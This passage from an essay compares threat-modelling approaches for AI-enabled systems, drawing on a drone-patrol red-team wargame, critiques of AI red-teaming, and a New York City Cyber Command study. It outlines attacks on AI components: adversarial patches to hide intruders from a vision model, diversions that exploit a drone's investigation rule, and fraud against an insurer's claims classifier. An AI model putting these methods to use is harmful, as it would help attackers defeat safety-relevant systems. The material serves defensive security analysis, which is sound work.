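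The defenders, or blue team, used STPA-Sec, which works back from unacceptable losses. They analysed the system's actual control structure and favoured defences that would help in several scenarios. The attackers, or red team, used a modified version of the same method without full knowledge of the design. They chose the losses they wanted to cause, then inferred what any system of this kind would have to do. They favoured attacks that would succeed against many possible designs, and listed the reconnaissance they would need to do first.

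The attackers inferred five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognising anything worth reporting. All five existed in the blue team's system. An outsider can therefore learn a lot about a process from what it has to achieve.

Both teams named the same four losses, but the defenders put death and injury first while the attackers put sensitive information first. The teams also found most of the same hazards, though the defenders missed the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

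Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail. Each was meant to stop the system from raising an alert when an unidentified person was present.

| Attack | Blue team's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly forces, for whom the system must not raise alerts | Friendly forces carry AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read | Fails |
| Put patches on intruders, with a pattern designed to make the vision model miss them | Considered training the model on such patterns and processing its input | Needs a practical test |
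| Create ambiguous signals elsewhere, so that the drone leaves its route to investigate | None | Succeeds |

In the attack that succeeded, the attackers used the drone's rule of investigating anything ambiguous to draw it away from the real threat, leaving the vision model intact. The insurer's queue has the same weakness, since a flood of doubtful claims can occupy the adjusters.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. The slides name 20 of the attacks, and by a rough count only five aim directly at a learned model. Most of the others target sensors, navigation, power or communications, and one overwhelms the operator with alerts from many drones at once.

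Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec leads red teams to consider the whole system and helps blue teams anticipate attacks. The range of attacks supports the first conclusion. The second has weaker support, because defenders who started from losses still missed more than half of the attacks. The published totals also don't show which of the missed attacks succeeded, so it's unclear how much anticipating an attack helped defenders stop it. All ten attacks that worked at least partly could be among the 11 that the defenders missed, or they could be the ten that the defenders foresaw but failed to stop.

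Referees judged the game largely on paper, which makes some attacks easier to score than others. They can see that no defence exists against a diversion, but they can't tell from a discussion whether a printed patch would fool a particular vision model. The successful diversion therefore doesn't show that attacks on rules work more often than attacks on models. Both teams also used the same theory and may have shared its blind spots, so a red team working through ATLAS might have found other attacks.

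This was also a single game with no comparison group. A blue team that applied STRIDE to the patrol might have listed the diversion as denial of service. The wargame is good evidence that attacks that exploit operating rules deserve attention, but it can't show that a team must start from losses to find them.

### Where red teams look

The wargame responded to Sinha's criticism that AI red teams neglect the system around the model and the real harm an attack would do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) also criticises these teams for ignoring easier routes to the same goal. For example, researchers may work hard to make a chatbot produce forbidden information that anyone could find with a web search. They may also pursue small improvements in an attack's success rate without asking what difference they would make.

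Suppose an attack on the insurer's classifier gets 80% of the gang's 200 claims paid, at £950 each, for a total of £152,000. If a red team raised the success rate to 90%, the total would rise to £171,000. If finance checked the payment total every week and stopped the fraud after one week instead of four, either figure would fall by about three-quarters. People who read a report that gave only the success rate wouldn't think of adding that check.

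Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red-teaming. Both sets of papers left out a large part of what an attacker could use. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported planning before the engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation. The cyber papers covered more stages of an attack but reported no attacks on AI components.

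Published papers may be a poor guide to commercial red-teaming. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, already works back from possible harms. But the criticism also comes from outside the institute. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current efforts focus on flaws in individual models and overlook the wider system of people and technology.

Some specialists would keep AI and cyber red-teaming separate. They argue that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and that imposing cybersecurity's structure on it could hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers follow the path of least resistance, whichever team is responsible for it. That is a good reason to test the whole system, but it doesn't require every red team to map a business flow. Sinha and colleagues make the narrower recommendation that, before an engagement,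 cyber red teams quantify the business or mission value of the AI system's assets and the likelihood that someone will exploit them.

The insurer could follow this advice with an asset list and a few estimates, but it would still need some knowledge of the business flow to put a value on a fraud score.

### How much a diagram can hold

Defenders of the data flow diagram can reply that a team is free to draw the adjusters, the claims manager and the finance clerk, and to label one arrow "600 payments a day" and another "checked monthly". On this view, if the insurer's first diagram omitted these facts, the team should add them.

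Mainstream guidance is moving toward business-flow mapping. MITRE's ATLAS entry on AI red teams, added in July 2026, recommends that exercises consider decision processes and human workflows along with models, data and infrastructure. It advises planners to diagram the "human decision points" as well as the system's components and boundaries, and to measure the effect on the overall system as well as on the AI component. A team that follows this advice will collect much of what a business-flow map contains.

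Adding people to the diagram solves only part of the problem, because the team also needs prompts to think about them. STRIDE's prompts for outside parties are spoofing and repudiation, which don't naturally lead a team to consider that ten overworked adjusters might approve claims in six minutes each. The adjusters are honest, properly logged in and authorised to make these decisions.

Engelberg and colleagues identify a similar gap in the lists of security properties that analysts use. "Response integrity", their term for a process producing the correct result, is typically missing from lists that weren't written for AI. A team using such a list could confirm that nobody altered a claim in transit and that only authorised software read it, without checking whether the claim should have been paid.

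Teams also need facts about the business process to decide how much human oversight an AI agent needs. MITRE recommends matching the amount of human approval for an agent's actions to the consequences of the task, with little oversight for minor, repetitive work. A team could mistake an automatic payment of £950 for such work if it doesn't know how many of these payments the system makes and how rarely anyone checks the total.

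Much of this dispute is therefore about names, because a data flow diagram that shows people, limits, volumes and delays is close to a business-flow map. The practical disagreement is whether the security architect must collect that information or may leave it out when the deadline is near.

### Mission-first threat modelling in New York

The most useful workplace evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling there between June and November 2017, as they report in *The Battle for New York*. The command had previously relied mainly on suppliers' security products that met city and industry guidelines.

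The researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity, adapted from military planning. An analyst states the organisation's objective, lists the assets that support it, and picks out the one on which the others depend. The analyst then asks what that asset does, what it requires to do so, and what could stop each requirement from being met. Finally, the analyst works out who or what could exploit those weaknesses and writes a defence plan.

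For the insurer, the objective might be to pay genuine small claims within a day. The pivotal asset could be the payment rule, which needs a reliable score, a correct invoice total and a sensible limit. An analyst who asked how the limit could become unsuitable might soon think of a manager changing it under pressure from a long queue. An analyst who knows how the claims department works can therefore use the method to find this threat without a full map.

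Twenty-five of the command's 67 employees completed the study. Each attended a one-hour class and then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job. On average, they finished an analysis and a defence plan in 36 minutes and 46 seconds.

Together, they produced 147 ways of reducing risk. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% would improve an existing defence and 36% were already in place. Two of the command's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats identified, although only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

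Thirty days later, 21 participants said they had carried out at least one of their ideas, and 20 were using concepts from the method in their daily work. Stevens and colleagues measured three of the new defences over 120 days:

- The command placed 1,331 new sensors on computers it had not been monitoring, and its staff responded to 541 intrusion attempts that the sensors identified.
- It introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, for 80 user accounts. This blocked attempts to take over five privileged accounts.
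- It invited outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours. They found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which the command then repaired.

These results are unusually concrete for research on threat modelling, but they need careful reading. The command's lead engineer for the sensors said all 541 intrusion attempts could have led to a successful attack or a loss of service, but nobody could test how many would have. Volunteers may also have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues, and one member of the research team worked for the command.

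The study shows that a brief analysis starting from the mission can lead to useful changes, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the starting point caused them. Employees who spent the same two hours on STRIDE, or on a checklist of basic controls, might have recommended the same sensors and login checks. Center of Gravity also differs from business-flow mapping. It starts with the mission but doesn't require a record of every decision, delay and payment.

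One result suggests that it also matters who takes part. Among people who had learned the same method, 16 of 18 technicians chose a digital security tool as their most important asset, while four of six people in support roles chose something like relationships, funding or policies. If the insurer invited only engineers to map its business flow, the map might still be mostly about software.

### Objections and replies

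A business-flow map goes out of date quickly, because a manager can change a rule without touching the code. Suppose each of the six steps on the insurer's map has a 5% chance of changing in any month. The chance that all six are still accurate after six months is 0.95^36, or about 16%.

Supporters reply that data flow diagrams become outdated too, and that the insurer can make its settings page report any change to the payment limit. The team can also take fast-changing numbers, such as the queue length, from the logs each time it reviews the map. These measures answer most of the objection for a small map with a named owner, but they wouldn't keep a 60-page description of the whole company current if nobody has to update it.

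Another objection is that the security team may spend weeks analysing a written procedure that nobody follows. Finding where practice differs from the written procedure is one reason to make the map, provided the team talks to staff and checks what they say against the records. In New York, four participants realised that their work relied too heavily on personal relationships instead of written policies, which none of them had previously considered a weakness. A team that copied the official procedure into a diagram would probably have missed this reliance. Two of the participants recommended putting existing informal agreements into law so that they would survive a change of personnel.

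Time is a harder problem. If drawing a map and keeping it current takes 120 hours a year, an architect with 30 systems would need 3,600 hours a year, nearly two full-time jobs. In New York, four of the five people who hadn't adopted threat modelling after 30 days said they were too busy with urgent tasks. The participants there had their leaders' support and were analysing their own jobs, whereas an architect who needs the finance department's records may wait weeks for permission.

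The best reply is to map only the flows that could cause serious harm. Mapping three systems would take 360 hours, or a little over two months of one person's time. The claims map would take 120 of those hours and cost £6,000 a year at £50 an hour. The raised payment limit, the threat that the other starting points were most likely to miss, could add £100,000 to the gang's takings in a month. Leaving aside the cost of the defences, the map would pay for itself if it prevented one such month about every 17 years. The same map would be poor value for a model that sorts suggestions from staff. This reasoning justifies mapping the insurer's payment system, but it doesn't support requiring a map for every AI system.

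The strongest evidence for treating mapping as a supplement is that many incidents involving AI come from missing ordinary security controls. MITRE describes a 2020 case at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Its source code repository was password-protected, but a configuration error let anyone register an account. An outside researcher got in and found production credentials and keys to storage containing 70,000 video samples. MITRE concludes that protection for machine learning should be built on top of good conventional security, including limited privileges, multi-factor authentication and monitoring.

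*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 89 attack scenarios and 854 machine-learning code repositories. The most frequent vulnerabilities in the repositories were denial of service and buffer overflow, an old programming error in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. The recommended defences included software updates as well as methods designed for machine learning. These results make it hard to defend spending weeks on a business-flow map while known software flaws remain unfixed, though they don't show how much money each kind of weakness costs.

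Supporters of mapping can point out that New York's command followed the applicable standards but still lacked multi-factor authentication on those accounts, and that employees recommended it after thinking about the mission. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks compliance covers the basics, but a short checklist might have found the same gap with less effort. The insurer should fix its logins before it maps anything, since a gang with an adjuster's password could approve its own claims without having to make them convincing.

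Finally, false claims concern the security architect as well as the fraud department. Fraud investigators probably understand the gang better than the architect does, but they may not know that paid claims enter the next training run labelled as honest, and the data scientists may not know how long an investigation takes. Someone has to put those facts together before the retraining date. To do this, the architect needs to read the business-flow map, though someone else can draw it.

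### A trial that would settle the matter

Stevens and colleagues called for researchers to compare threat-modelling methods, ideally in real workplaces. A trial of the three starting points would need to separate the effect of the method from the effects of extra time and better-informed participants.

The organisers could recruit 75 teams of four practitioners and choose five real systems, including at least one in which no money changes hands. Fifteen teams would analyse each system. The organisers would randomly assign five of them to start from the system diagram, five from assets and known attacks, and five from the business flow. All 15 would receive the same documents, equal training and the same opportunity to question staff. Each team could spend up to 40 person-hours, so the trial would take at most 3,000.

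The number of teams comes from a common rule of thumb. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups requires about 16 ÷ d² teams per group, where d is the difference in standard deviations. For a large difference of 0.8, that is 16 ÷ 0.64 = 25 teams for each starting point. A moderate difference of 0.5 would require 64 for each, or 192 in all. Small trials are risky here because teams vary so much, as they did in the student research on STRIDE.

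About half the teams using each starting point should include somebody who does the work every day, such as an adjuster. If diagram teams with an adjuster did as well as business-flow teams, the insurer could invite adjusters to its sessions and keep starting from diagrams. The organisers would need more than 75 teams to measure the effect of including such a person precisely.

The organisers also need to decide which threats are real. They can't rely on incidents alone, because a company that fixes a threat will never see the attack, so they should keep a copy of each system as it was at the start. They would combine the teams' findings, rewrite them in a common format and give them to testers who don't know which method produced them. The testers would try the technical attacks on the copy and check the human steps through exercises, because testing only the software would favour the diagram.

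The organisers would then follow the real systems for a year. An attack or failure that no team had listed would count as a miss for all 15 teams on that system. The organisers should also count false alarms, since a team could otherwise do well by listing everything it could think of.

Finance staff outside the teams would estimate the potential loss from each confirmed threat, using the same assumptions for all of them. If a team had described one fraud in two ways, they would have to count the £190,000 only once. Harm with no obvious price, such as the disclosure of a claimant's injury, would need a separate score.

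The scoring matters because the methods could do well on different measures. Suppose the average results for the insurer were as follows.

| Starting point | Confirmed threats | Potential loss a month | Hours | Threats per hour | Potential loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System diagram | 18 | £200,000 | 20 | 0.9 | £10,000 |
| Assets and known attacks | 15 | £270,000 | 30 | 0.5 | £9,000 |
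| Business flow | 12 | £480,000 | 40 | 0.3 | £12,000 |

In this invented result, the diagram teams find threats three times as fast as the business-flow teams, but the business-flow teams find more than twice as much potential loss, so each side could claim to have won. The organisers should therefore publish their main measure before the trial starts. Potential loss found within a fixed number of hours would be a sensible choice. Teams should also record when they find each threat, so the organisers can see what the diagram teams would have missed if everyone had stopped after 20 hours.

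The organisers should also say in advance what results would change their minds. There would be a strong case for treating business-flow mapping as core work on high-stakes systems if the teams using it repeatedly found large, confirmed losses that other teams with the same staffing and hours missed. A general requirement to map the business flow would be hard to justify if the other teams found those losses just as quickly, or if the advantage appeared only on systems that make payments.
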